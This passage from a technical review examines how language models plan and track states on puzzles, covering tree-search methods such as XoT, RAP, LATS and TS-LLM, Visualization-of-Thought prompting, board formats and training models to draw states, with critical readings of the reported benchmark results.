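| Training puzzles | 1,225 | 300 | 1,000 |
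| Test puzzles | 137 | 119 | 183 |
| Simulations per move | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Simulations in a revision | 500 | 50 | 500 |

Taken literally, the reward for the 8-puzzle and the cube requires a program that can find the length of the shortest solution. Such a program could solve the puzzle without a network or a language model. Running one is feasible for puzzles this small, but a larger puzzle would need a different reward.

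One network predicts both the value of a state and the probability of each move. It has two hidden layers, of 128 and 256 units, and Ding and colleagues put its size at about a million parameters. Their figure for GPT-3.5, the language model, is 175,000 times larger.

In each round, the program attempts training puzzles with MCTS, records the visit shares and the eventual result for each state it passes through, and adjusts the network to predict both. The improved network then guides the next round. Ding and colleagues ran three rounds of ten episodes each, which they call "self-play", a term from board games, although a puzzle has no opponent.

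The network gets very little training. On the Game of 24, a training round took about 1,045 calls to the network, or roughly 104 per episode. Solving a test puzzle took about 88 calls, so an episode is probably one attempt at one puzzle, which would make the whole training about thirty attempts.

On a new puzzle, the program searches, takes the most-visited move at each step, and turns the path into text. Each step contains the move and the resulting state, such as "12 * 2 = 24 (left: 9 10 24)". For the 8-puzzle, the text shows the full board after every slide. The language model receives this text in one prompt and writes the answer. If the user wants several solutions, the program samples many paths, removes duplicates, and puts the three most frequent paths in the same prompt.

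The path may be wrong, so XoT also has a revision loop. The language model reads the path and identifies the faulty step. The program returns to the state before that step, runs more simulations from there, and produces a new path.

One of the paper's examples starts from 2, 9, 10 and 12. The path is 12 × 2 = 24, then 24 − 10 = 14, then 9 + 14 = 23. The model should identify the second step as the mistake, because it leaves 9 and 14, which cannot make 24. The search would then resume from 9, 10 and 24, where it can find 10 − 9 = 1 and 1 × 24 = 24.

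The revision prompts for the 8-puzzle and the cube begin by stating that the path has failed, so the model only has to locate the error. The program seems to ask for a revision only after a failure, since the number of added calls is close to the failure rate. On the Game of 24, the search alone failed on 37% of the puzzles, and allowing one revision added an average of 0.38 GPT-4 calls per puzzle. The figures for the other two puzzles match about as closely. With up to three revisions, XoT solved between 63% and 96% of the test puzzles, depending on the puzzle and the language model.

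### Reasoning via Planning: the model as simulator

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Reasoning via Planning (RAP), a version of MCTS that involves no training. The same language model serves as an agent, which proposes or rates moves, and as a "world model", which predicts the state that follows a move.

Plans in the Blocksworld puzzles use four actions: picking up a block from the table, unstacking it from another block, putting it down on the table, and stacking it on another block. Moving a block takes two actions, so a six-step problem takes three moves. An ordinary program lists the legal actions in the current state. The language model then describes what an action changes, for example that the hand now holds the brown block, and the program updates its description of the state.

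The reward for an action has two parts. One is the log probability that the language model assigns to the action. The other grows with the number of goal conditions the new state meets, and becomes very large when the state meets them all.

RAP has no trained network to supply P, so it uses an older selection rule called UCT:

```
Q(s,a) + w · √( ln N(s) / N(child) )
```

N(child) is the number of visits to the state that the move leads to. With the earlier numbers and w = 1, move A scores 1.00 and move B scores 1.30, so this rule also picks B, but only because the program has tried it less. The rule gives no usable score to a move with zero visits, so Hao and colleagues use a quick reward estimate for those moves. This matters because RAP runs only 10 or 20 simulations in all. In each simulation, the program continues from the new state, taking the action with the best quick reward, until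 it reaches the goal or a depth limit. After the last simulation, it returns the path with the highest reward.

Hao and colleagues tested the method with LLaMA-33B on 201 problems with at most five blocks:

| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, chain of thought | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, best of 10 chains | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 50% | 63% | 40% |
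| RAP, 10 simulations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| RAP, 20 simulations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

Ten independent chains barely helped, so extra attempts alone explain little of the search's gain. Overall, RAP with 20 simulations solved 64% of the problems, compared with 48% for GPT-4 with a chain of thought. Nearly all of this lead comes from the shorter problems. On the 114 six-step problems, the difference was two percentage points, or about two problems.

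In one example, chain of thought satisfied the second goal condition first, which blocked the first condition. RAP made the same mistake in its early simulations but improved on chain of thought by exploring other orders and finding a working plan.

A test with a larger model, Llama-2 70B, covered longer plans in a set of 602 problems. With ten simulations, RAP solved 51% of them, compared with 5% for a chain of thought, but its success rate fell from 74% at six steps to 9% at twelve. In an easier version, every worked example in the prompt had a plan of the same length as the solution, which showed the model how long its plan should be. RAP's overall success rate then rose to 65%.

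### Language Agent Tree Search: real feedback

RAP explores states that the language model has predicted. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) introduces LATS, which uses real states where possible. It carries out each proposed action in an environment, such as a search tool, a shopping site or a set of software tests, and includes the response in the new state.

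The language model judges a state only after seeing this response. The state's value combines the model's score with a measure of agreement, which is higher when the model proposes the same action repeatedly. The program then continues from the best state until the attempt ends. If the attempt fails, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the program includes it in later prompts. Zhou and colleagues call this step reflection.

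LATS was tested with GPT-3.5 on 100 questions from HotPotQA, each of which requires facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. ReAct, a prompting method that alternates reasoning with tool use, answered 32% correctly, and 42% when it could take the best of 250 attempts. LATS reached 63% with 50 attempts and five proposed actions per expansion. In these tests the environment indicated whether an answer was right, which an ordinary search tool cannot do. The results therefore apply to tasks with a reliable final check.

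Changing one part of the method at a time lowered the success rate to 37% without the model's score for each state, 42% with depth-first search in place of MCTS, and 58% without reflection. The scores and MCTS thus contributed far more than the written reflections on failure.

For programming, each action is a complete program and the reward is the share of tests it passes. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks, GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 92.7%. Reflexion, a simpler method with feedback and reflection but no tree, had already reached 91.0%, so the tree accounts for only about three more tasks. With GPT-3.5, the gain over Reflexion was much larger, from 68.1% to 83.8%.

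Zhou and colleagues also ran the three search methods on the Game of 24 with GPT-3.5. Tree of Thoughts solved 20%, RAP 40% and LATS 44%. The puzzle offers no outside feedback on unfinished states, and they attribute LATS's small lead over RAP to the agreement measure. The gap between Tree of Thoughts and both MCTS methods suggests that updating estimates during the search helps when the model's individual ratings are poor.

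### A trained judge for the model's own steps

In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) still used a language model to propose steps, but trained a second one to evaluate them. To build this system, TS-LLM, they first fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on solved training puzzles. They sampled many solutions from it and marked each as right or wrong. They then trained another copy of the model, with an added output layer, to predict whether an unfinished solution would turn out right.

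They compared this judge with prompted ones on the Game of 24, using breadth-first search throughout:

| Proposer | Judge | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prompted | 15.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-7B, trained | 19.1% |
| LLaMA2-7B, fine-tuned | LLaMA2-7B, prompted | 9.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5, prompted | 21.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B, fine-tuned | LLaMA2-7B, trained | 64.8% |

When the fine-tuned model proposed moves, using the trained judge instead of GPT-3.5's ratings added 44 points, even though GPT-3.5 was a much stronger general model. When GPT-3.5 proposed moves, the same judge added less than 4 points. A judge cannot select a good move that the proposer never suggests, and this one had been trained only on the fine-tuned model's solutions, not on GPT-3.5's.

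Feng and colleagues then tried different versions of MCTS. One commits to a move after each batch of simulations, like AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. In another, MCTS-Rollout, every simulation starts from the original puzzle, so the program can still change its first move.

| Method on the Game of 24 | Solved | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 12.7% | 76 |
| Several chains, with a vote weighted by a trained model | 50.6% | 684 |
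| Breadth-first search | 64.8% | 369 |
| MCTS, committing after each move | 63.3% | 412 |
| MCTS-Rollout | 71.3% | 670 |

The committing version of MCTS did no better than breadth-first search, and MCTS-Rollout used about 80% more tokens to gain 6.5 points. MCTS helped far more on deep problems. On chess endgames of up to 50 steps, the win rate was 97% with the committing version and 68% with breadth-first search.

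The number of moves sampled at each state affected results on the Game of 24 more than the choice of algorithm did. MCTS-Rollout solved 43.8% of the puzzles with at most 6 samples per state, 71.3% with 20, and 80.7% with 50. TS-LLM never adds moves to a state after first expanding it, so a small sample of the 36 or fewer possible first moves can exclude every solution before the search begins.

### What each version needs

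| | Source of the next state | Judge | Training puzzles | Main running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XoT | Exact code | Small trained network | 300 to 1,225 | One to three language-model calls per puzzle |
| RAP | The language model's prediction | Token probabilities and goal conditions met | None | Up to hundreds of short calls |
| LATS | A real environment, where one exists | The language model's score and agreement | None | About 173,000 tokens per solved HotPotQA question |
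| TS-LLM | The text written so far | Trained language model | About 1,000 for the Game of 24 | A few hundred tokens per Game of 24 puzzle, plus the judge's work |

XoT cannot train or search without an exact simulator. RAP can search without one, but the accuracy of its predicted states limits the quality of its search, and searching through many paths can make a wrong prediction more harmful. A false state that appears to meet every goal condition earns the largest reward, so the program will choose it over a correctly predicted path that is still unfinished. A final check with exact code would catch such a plan.

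LATS does not rely on predicted states, but it must be able to return to earlier ones. For a text puzzle, the program can restore an earlier state by copying the earlier text into a new prompt. It cannot restore the state before a purchase on a live shopping site. In Sokoban, some moves are permanent, but the program can still return to an earlier state if it saves a copy of the warehouse before each push.

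A poor reward makes the search fail on most problems even when the simulator works. In one Blocksworld test, RAP solved 88% of problems when its reward combined action probability with the count of goal conditions, 46% with action probability alone, and 21% with the count alone. It solved 14% when the only reward came from asking the model whether each step was correct. With no reward, it solved 2%, the same as chain-of-thought prompting on four-step problems.

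RAP's stronger reward depends on access to token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) therefore used a separate evaluator when it applied RAP to Blocksworld with Anthropic's Claude models. The study's own method reduced token use by branching only where alternatives seemed necessary. The test had only ten problems, so it provides little evidence about success rates. One way of deciding when to branch explored too little on these puzzles.

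For tasks without an exact reward, Ding and colleagues suggest letting the language model score the result. In a preliminary test with GPT-3.5, XoT merged overlapping legal documents and scored 8.17 out of 10, against 7.72 for Tree of Thoughts. It used about 15,300 tokens per task instead of 51,500, but lost its usual advantage of needing only one to three short calls.

The two trained systems also need to train on puzzles like the ones they will face. A designer who changes the goal or the rules may have to retrain them, and Ding and colleagues warn that changes in the environment can make the suggested paths wrong.

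A search needs more simulations when there are more moves to choose from. The survey by Wei and colleagues gives typical ranges of 16 to 128 simulations for mathematics and logic, and 20 to 50 for agents. Twenty simulations are enough to try every first move on the 8-puzzle or the Pocket Cube, but often not on the Game of 24, where Ding and colleagues used 200. If there are too few simulations to try each move once, the program mostly follows the initial ratings from the network or language model, and the search doesn't correct mistakes in those ratings.

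## Prompting the model to draw the state after each step

The Visualization-of-Thought (VoT) prompt adds one sentence to the problem, "Visualize the state after each reasoning step." It includes no worked examples. The model's reply alternates between steps and drawings until it reaches an answer. The drawings are text, usually grids of characters or coloured-square emoji. Wu and colleagues took the idea from the "mind's eye", the human ability to picture things that are out of sight.

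In the formulas below, x is the problem. The reasoning steps are z₁, z₂ and so on, and the drawings are v₁, v₂ and so on. The symbol ~ means that the model generates the item on its left from the text listed after the vertical bar.

```
Chain of thought, next step:  zᵢ₊₁ ~ p( z | x, z₁…zᵢ )
VoT, drawing:                 vᵢ   ~ p( v | prompt, x, z₁…zᵢ, v₁…vᵢ₋₁ )
VoT, next step:               zᵢ₊₁ ~ p( z | prompt, x, z₁…zᵢ, v₁…vᵢ )
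```

The formulas describe ordinary text generation, since a language model always generates new text from everything before it. The order matters because each drawing vᵢ comes after the step it depicts and before the next step, so it can influence what the model writes next. A drawing made after the final answer would come too late to affect the steps or the answer.

### A route drawn move by move

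In this invented map, H is the house, O is the office, dots are road and # marks an obstacle. As in Wu and colleagues' navigation task, each instruction covers a whole straight stretch of road. The model marks its current position with @ and the road it has already travelled with x.

```
Map            After "right"   After "down"    After "right"
H . . # #      H x @ # #       H x x # #       H x x # #
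# # . # #      # # . # #       # # x # #       # # x # #
# # . . O      # # . . O       # # @ . O       # # x x @
```

After the second move, the only unvisited road next to @ is on its right, so the model can read the next move from the drawing. But suppose it copies the bottom row backwards:

```
Wrong drawing after "down"
H x x # #
# # x # #
O . @ # #
```

The office now appears on the left, so moving left seems correct, but the real map has an obstacle there. The correct map is still in the prompt, so the model may detect the conflict, but no program checks the drawing against the map. If the model copies its next drawing from this one, the error will persist.

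Wu and colleagues' scoring would give this route partial credit. Their program carries out the instructions one by one and skips any that break the rules, so a route can contain illegal moves and still succeed. "Right, down, left" completes two of the three stretches, which counts as 67% complete but not as a success.

Drawing the state after each step makes the output longer. A route with seven stretches on a 7-by-9 map takes seven drawings of 63 squares each, or 441 squares, but the model still produces them all in one call.

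The prompt does not specify a style of drawing, and GPT-4 used nearly 30 different symbols to track its progress on the maps. It sometimes used arrows, which show both position and direction, or numbered the squares in order. In some answers it redrew the road behind it as obstacles, which stopped it from going back.

### Results with GPT-4

Wu and colleagues tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4, set to always choose the most likely next token. They compared VoT with the prompt "Let's think step by step" and with that prompt preceded by "Don't use visualization." They also gave GPT-4 Vision the puzzles as images, along with the step-by-step prompt.

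The first of the four tasks, route planning, used 496 maps. Next-step prediction had 2,520 questions, in which the model had to predict the next instruction of a route from the first few. Tiling had 796 questions. The fourth task described a 3-by-3 grid in words, as a walk past nine objects such as a torch and a microwave oven. The model then had to follow a second walk and name the object at the end. This task had 200 grids and no picture version.

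| Task and measure | Chain of thought | Drawing forbidden | Image of the puzzle | VoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planning, reached the office | 9.48% | 10.28% | 5.65% | 14.72% |
| Route planning, average share completed | 37.02% | 37.17% | 33.36% | 40.77% |
| Next step | 48.61% | 48.49% | 46.59% | 55.28% |
| Tiling | 54.15% | 46.98% | 49.62% | 63.94% |
| Navigation described in words | 54.00% | 35.50% | not tested | 59.00% |

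VoT had the highest score on every measure. Its lead was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with chain of thought on the word task, where VoT solved 118 grids and chain of thought solved 108.

The scores are less impressive when compared with guessing. On tiling, chain of thought scored only four points above the 50% expected from guessing, and VoT scored 14 points above. The next-step task has four possible directions, but the road always turns at the end of a stretch, which leaves two. Guessing between those two would also get 50%, slightly more than chain of thought and about five points less than VoT. In route planning, where guessing rarely works, VoT reached the office on 73 maps and chain of thought on 47, but both failed on most maps.

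The comparison with chain of thought also understates the effect of drawing, because GPT-4 sometimes drew without being told to. On tiling, it drew in 57% of its chain-of-thought answers and 87% of its VoT answers. Its score rose with the amount of drawing, from 47% when drawing was forbidden to 54% with chain of thought and 64% with VoT. On the word task, it scored 18.5 points lower when drawing was forbidden than with chain of thought. The ban may have discouraged other useful notes too, so the lack of drawings may not explain the whole drop. In route planning, GPT-4 hardly ever drew unless told to, and the ban made almost no difference.

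VoT's advantage also varied with the length of the route. In next-step prediction, VoT raised the score from 51% to 64% on maps with five stretches, but only from 45% to 53% on maps with seven. On maps with three stretches, chain of thought did better by only two questions out of 32.

### What the drawings contributed

Wu and colleagues checked the last drawing in each VoT answer in the navigation and tiling tasks. About half of these drawings obeyed the rules of the puzzle, for example by not letting two pieces overlap, but only 26% in navigation and 24% in tiling showed the correct state. When the drawing was correct, the answer was right in 65% of navigation cases and 77% of tiling cases.

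These figures also let us estimate how often GPT-4 answered correctly without a correct final drawing. If they cover all the tiling questions, GPT-4 produced both a correct drawing and a right answer on about 19% of them (0.2425 × 0.772). It answered 64% correctly overall, so the other 45 percentage points came from the 76% of questions without a correct drawing. Its success rate on those questions was about 60%, compared with 77% when the drawing was correct. Around 70% of its right answers therefore came without a correct final drawing.

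One possible reason is that a drawing with one misplaced square can still show which piece fits. Another is that a guess between two pieces is right half the time. GPT-4 also reasoned in words, which did not always agree with its drawings. It sometimes described a move correctly but drew it wrongly, or drew a valid layout but chose the wrong piece. The gap between 60% and 77% also doesn't prove that a correct drawing causes a right answer, because an easy puzzle is easier both to draw and to solve.

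*SVoT* (2026) tries to improve models' low drawing accuracy by training them to produce states and drawings that a program can check.

Small changes in the prompt's wording greatly affected when GPT-4 drew the state. When Wu and colleagues deleted the word "reasoning" from the prompt, GPT-4 often worked out a whole route before drawing it, and its performance fell. This fits Wei and colleagues' earlier finding that reasoning written after the answer does not help.

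A more explicit instruction had the opposite effect. On the word task, GPT-4 had drawn as many pictures as it took steps in only 20% of its answers. Telling it to "use ascii-art to visualize", which means drawing pictures with keyboard characters, raised this to 98.5%. The score rose from 59% to 62.5%, a difference of only seven grids, which is small enough to be chance.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the ability may come from code in the training data, where programmers use ASCII art in comments to show how a data structure changes. They give examples of such comments but do not test the explanation.

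### Weaker models and a task better suited to arithmetic

VoT did not reliably help weaker models. The table gives the chain-of-thought score first and the VoT score second.

| Model | Reached the office | Next step | Tiling | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.6% → 1.6% | 17.4% → 13.1% | 44.1% → 48.0% | 8.5% → 9.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0% → 0.2% | 28.7% → 26.8% | 47.2% → 46.7% | 16.5% → 15.5% |
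| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 2.6% → 5.9% | 49.0% → 54.1% | 56.4% → 56.0% | 26.0% → 32.5% |

The two weakest models were at or below chance on tiling with either prompt. On route planning, GPT-3.5 guessed at random in nearly half of its chain-of-thought answers and sometimes continued until it ran out of tokens. VoT reduced the guessing but did not produce more successful routes. With VoT, the larger Llama model improved on both navigation tasks that use maps, but not on tiling. Its gain on the word task was 13 grids out of 200, which could be due to chance.

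Some spatial problems are easier without a drawing. Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on walks around a ring of 12 places. The walker's final position is the remainder when the net number of steps is divided by 12, so a walk of 15 steps clockwise and 3 steps back ends at the start. GPT-4 often did this arithmetic. It solved 52.5% of 200 such problems with chain of thought and 49.5% with VoT. The difference is only six problems, so it is weak evidence that drawing did harm, but drawing clearly gave no advantage. When a single number can describe the state, a drawing gives the model little useful information and more text to get wrong.

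### Writing out the state with models from 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test of the VoT prompt on planning puzzles with a current reasoning model. The GPT-4 results may not apply to such a model, because a model trained to reason at length can write down or draw states before it answers without being prompted to.

The closest test of the prompt itself comes from *OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026), which collected more than 1,000 Olympiad science problems that spread the necessary information over several images. It compared VoT with other common prompts on vision-language models, which accept both images and text, and found no statistically significant difference between the prompts. These problems require scientific knowledge and careful reading of diagrams, so the result may not apply to a sliding puzzle.

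A larger study, *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025), tested written states, without drawings, on standard planning problems. Its updated version, which includes plans generated between June and September 2026, compared four prompts on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and smaller open models. Two prompts described the problem in ordinary English, one with a worked example and one without. The third, also in English, had the model track the state as it planned. The fourth gave the problem and a worked example in PDDL, the formal language that conventional planning programs read.

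The table shows the share of plans that were valid, meaning that every action was legal and the plan reached the goal. The planner delivers packages by truck and aeroplane in Logistics, takes passengers to their floors in Elevator, and schedules observations from space in Satellite.

| Prompt | Blocksworld, 3 blocks | Blocksworld, more blocks | Logistics | Elevator | Satellite | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
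| English, no example | 64% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 16% |
| English, one example | 51% | 0% | 0% | 57% | 10% | 23% |
| English, state tracking | 49% | 69% | 0% | 39% | 17% | 39% |
| PDDL, one example | 63% | 62% | 47% | 60% | 57% | 58% |

State tracking comes second overall, well ahead of the other two English prompts. Nearly all of this lead comes from the larger Blocksworld problems, where the other two scored zero. With one worked example, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of these problems and had identical averages on other measures, including 12.85 corrections needed per plan. Three models from different companies are unlikely to fail in exactly the same way, so the fault probably lies in the prompt or in the code that read the answers. On the other four problem sets, state tracking has no advantage over one worked example, with a simple average of 26% against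 30%.

The averages have another weakness. Armony and colleagues expected 16,000 plans but discarded 5,479 because the model returned nothing, ran out of time or wrote something their program could not read as a plan. The losses were uneven, so each prompt's average covers a different mix of models and problems.

Results for individual models are just as mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 100% of three-block problems with state tracking and between 28% and 38% with the other prompts. Nearly all the actions in its plans with those other prompts were correct, so the plans seem to have stopped too early, and state tracking may simply have got the model to finish them. The other three commercial models solved at least 99% of these problems with any prompt. On Elevator, GPT 6 Sol solved every problem with one worked example and none with state tracking, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% with the example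 and 100% with state tracking.

State tracking had a clearer effect on whether the actions were legal. On Satellite, 96% of the state-tracking plans contained only legal actions, compared with 44% for one worked example, but only 17% reached the goal. On Elevator, 91% contained only legal actions, compared with 61% for one worked example, but only 39% reached the goal. As in Schepanowski and Ling's test on the 8-puzzle, legal moves alone did not lead to a solution. On Logistics, state tracking did not even make the actions legal.

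With models from 2025, state tracking was the worst of the four prompts, producing 26% valid plans compared with 47% for plain English without an example. That test covered only three-block Blocksworld and Logistics, so its results can't be compared directly with the full 2026 averages. Together, the two sets of results give little reason to expect that asking for the state will improve planning in general. PDDL was the most dependable prompt for the newer models, with the best score on three of the five problem sets and close to the best on the other two.

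*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined drawings more directly, although a separate program did the drawing. The model asked for a change to a picture, such as a highlighted object or an extra line, and the program returned the edited picture. The test set contained 1,200 problems in 12 categories. In a control condition, the program returned pictures with deliberate errors.

On 100 spatial puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 69% when it reasoned in words about the original picture and 41% when it could request changes to the picture. It scored 45% when given deliberately faulty pictures, so the intended drawings were no better than wrong ones. It scored 53% when it made requests but never saw a new picture. Over all 1,200 problems, its score fell from 50.2% with words alone to 44.6% with drawings. OpenAI's o3 hardly changed, going from 43.5% to 43.8%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open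 model Qwen3-VL lost between one and three points.

The models usually asked for sensible changes, but carrying them out correctly was the weakest stage. In three-dimensional scenes, the faulty pictures lowered accuracy by more than ten points, so the models were using what they saw. The VoT analysis did not include this kind of experiment, which changes the drawing but not the puzzle. The result supports the idea that a wrong drawing can mislead a model, and shows that a capable model can lose accuracy when it works with drawings at all.

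### How the board is presented

A model can also fail because it misreads the board in the prompt, before it makes a move or draws anything. In a text grid, a square and the one below it are a whole row of characters apart, so the model has to work out that they touch. An adjacency list avoids this by stating which squares a player can reach from each square.

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) compared adjacency lists with character grids as formats for mazes. With prompts that called for reasoning, three of the four models did much better with adjacency lists. The most common mistake was heading straight for the exit and ignoring the walls. The prompt also mattered, and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 78% when told to reason step by step. Grids are easier for people to read but are not necessarily the best format for a model, and this may also be true of the grids that VoT produces.

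*Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same 500 puzzles throughout and changed only how clearly the pictures showed them. The player must draw one unbroken line through a grid from a start to an exit and follow the rules set by the symbols on the board, for example by separating stones of different colours. The researchers marked the start and exit with letters, numbered the rows and columns, printed coordinates in every cell, and finally replaced the symbols with words. The table gives the share of puzzles solved by the three strongest of the seven models.

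| Version of the board | Qwen 3.5 397B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 14.4% | 8.2% | 2.2% |
| Start and exit marked | 32.6% | 23.0% | 9.2% |
| Rows and columns numbered | 16.8% | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| Both | 45.8% | 35.0% | 22.4% |
| Coordinates in every cell | 47.8% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Coordinates, and symbols as words | 48.4% | 37.6% | 26.2% |
| Text description, no picture | 38.0% | 33.9% | 16.6% |

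The largest model solved more than three times as many puzzles with the clearest picture as with the original. Marking the start and exit accounted for over half of this gain. On the original pictures, the same model recognised the exit only 48% of the time and often mistook it for ordinary path. Long reasoning did not make up for such mistakes. The model averaged roughly 24,000 to 36,000 tokens per puzzle, depending on difficulty, and still solved only one in seven.

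The best pictures also beat the text description for all three models, by 6 to 10 points. So a picture can work better than text if its labels are clear, although in 2023 GPT-4 Vision did worse with plain images than GPT-4 did with text grids. The two weakest models, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2, scored below 1% on every picture.

Small layout changes sometimes had large effects. Adding grid lines to the original picture raised the largest model's score from 14.4% to 15.8%. Leaving a blank margin for labels, without printing any, lowered it to 4.4%. The three strongest models placed the start or exit one square from its true position in 17% to 46% of cases, apparently because they counted the margin as part of the board. With numbers in the margin, this error fell to 4% or 5% of cases.

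Kaesberg and colleagues built these aids by hand for one kind of puzzle and tested only open models, so the gain may differ in size on other boards or with the strongest commercial models. The same approach is easy to try elsewhere, because a program that already stores the state can print the coordinates and mark the goal each time it sends the board to the model.

Clearer pictures of the boards mainly reduced position errors. Averaged over the seven models, the share of lines that joined the correct start and exit rose from 12% to about 90%. The share that avoided squares containing symbols, as the rules require, stayed between 60% and 68% on all the pictures. Even with the clearest pictures, the models solved far fewer of the hardest puzzles than the easy ones, while people in an earlier study solved 98% of the puzzles.

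## Training models to draw or imagine the state

With the VoT prompt, only about a quarter of GPT-4's final drawings showed the correct state. Training can make drawings more accurate, because a program that simulates the puzzle can supply thousands of correct examples for the model to imitate. Training can also teach a model to produce images instead of drawing with text characters. Researchers have trained models to draw text grids, to generate a picture after each reasoning step, and to plan in pictures without any words. They have also trained models to produce hidden vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent a picture inside the model without displaying it. These methods all require training data for the puzzle, and the skill may not carry over to puzzles that look different.

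### Text grids

*Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured drawing and reading separately. The test descriptions give the relative positions of up to eight objects, in terms such as "above" or "lower-left", and the model must say where one object lies relative to another. This depends on getting a layout right, though most of it is not planning.

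All six untrained models were 13 to 27 points more accurate at describing grids than at drawing them. GPT-4.1, for example, drew 54% of the described relations correctly, while 73% of its statements about a finished grid were true. The two scores aren't quite comparable, since a model can leave a difficult relation out of a description but must place every object in a drawing.

The table shows how often some of the models answered correctly from the text alone, after drawing their own grid in the same reply, and when given a correct grid.

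| Model | Text only | Own grid first | Correct grid supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.3% | 91.9% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8% | 83.8% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0% | 66.6% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained to draw | 82.2% | 79.1% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained to draw and read | 82.7% | 83.1% | 86.2% |

Drawing a sketch before answering lowered each untrained model's score by 1 to 8 points. Bad sketches did only a little harm because the models seem to have taken most answers from the text. GPT-OSS-20B drew only 43% of the relations correctly but still answered 92% of the questions correctly. A program can also use a sketch to flag answers that are more likely to be wrong, by checking whether the answer and the sketch agree. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Qwen3-30B was right 82.5% of the time when its answer agreed with its own grid, compared with 66.6% overall.

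Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B on 4,000 examples of turning a description into a grid, with no questions to answer. Its drawing accuracy rose from 29% to 68%, and its accuracy at answering questions without drawing rose from 75.0% to 82.2%. Training the model to describe finished grids instead left its accuracy on those questions at 73.7%. Both versions learned from the same layouts, so the improvement must have come from practice at drawing.

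Huang and colleagues' results provide little evidence for their claim that accurate sketches now support the model's reasoning. The model trained only to draw still did worse when it drew first, scoring 79.1% when it drew and answered in one reply and 81.3% when the question came in a second message. The model trained in both directions gained 0.4 percentage points from drawing, or four questions in 1,000.

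Some of the benefit carried over to other question sets. On StepGame, which asks for the direction between two objects after a chain of relations, training to draw raised the score from 54.9% to 64.8%, while training to read lowered it to 48.8%. On a set of route-finding questions, training to draw raised the score from 17.8% to 34.8%, so the model still failed about two thirds of them. Training to draw produced its largest gain, 43 points, on SpartQA, but training to read raised the score there by 44 points, so that gain is not specific to drawing.

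### A picture after each step

Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought (MVoT) alternates reasoning steps with drawings, as VoT does, but uses generated pictures instead of text grids. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Imagine while Reasoning in Space*, built it on Anole-7B, an open model that generates both text and images. Anole generates an image as a sequence of tokens, each standing for a small visual pattern from a fixed list. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Anole on reasoning steps paired with correct pictures of the resulting states.

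Ordinary training rewards only the probability of the correct token, so it treats a nearly identical pattern and a completely different one as equally wrong. Li and colleagues therefore added a second term, the token discrepancy loss:

```
total loss        = ordinary loss + discrepancy loss
discrepancy loss  = sum, over all positions and all tokens, of
                    (distance from the correct token) × (predicted probability)
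```

Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.7, a similar token at distance 0.1 a probability of 0.2, and a very different token at distance 4 a probability of 0.1. The discrepancy loss is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.42. If the two wrong tokens swap probabilities, it rises to 0.81, while the ordinary loss stays the same. In the Maze task, 93% of the pictures showed the move correctly with the discrepancy loss, compared with 64% without it. The model answered 93% of the problems correctly with it and 75% without.

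The three tasks test state tracking, because the model receives the moves and must predict their outcome. In Maze, it predicts where a walk ends. In MiniBehavior, it predicts whether an agent manages to pick up a printer and put it on a table. In FrozenLake, it predicts what happens to a character crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice. All versions below used the same base model and the same training puzzles.

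| Version of Anole-7B | Maze | MiniBehavior | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 71.7% | 72.5% | 77.9% |
| Text steps with coordinates and a written layout | 97.9% | 98.1% | 61.5% |
| Text steps with coordinates, no layout | 70.2% | 60.0% | 59.7% |
| MVoT | 93.0% | 95.1% | 85.6% |

Reasoning in text worked better than MVoT's pictures on two of the three tasks, as long as the model first wrote out the whole layout. On FrozenLake, the text-based model had to locate many holes in a detailed picture, and about 91% of its mistakes came from wrong hole coordinates. Its score fell from 94% on 3-by-3 grids to 39% on 6-by-6 grids, while MVoT stayed above 83% at every size. MVoT's advantage therefore depends on how hard the original picture is to describe in words.

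Li and colleagues also gave MVoT's pictures to GPT-4o, which raised its FrozenLake score from 47% with chain of thought to 80%. But the small model that made the pictures scored 86% by itself, so GPT-4o's gain came mostly from using the output of a model that was already better at the task.

### Plans made only of pictures

In *Visual Planning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) removed text altogether and made the model find the route itself. They used LVM-7B, a model trained only on images and video. Given a picture of the starting state, it generates a picture of the state after each move until it reaches the goal. A program works out each move by comparing consecutive pictures. An answer counts as an exact match only if the route is legal and as short as possible.

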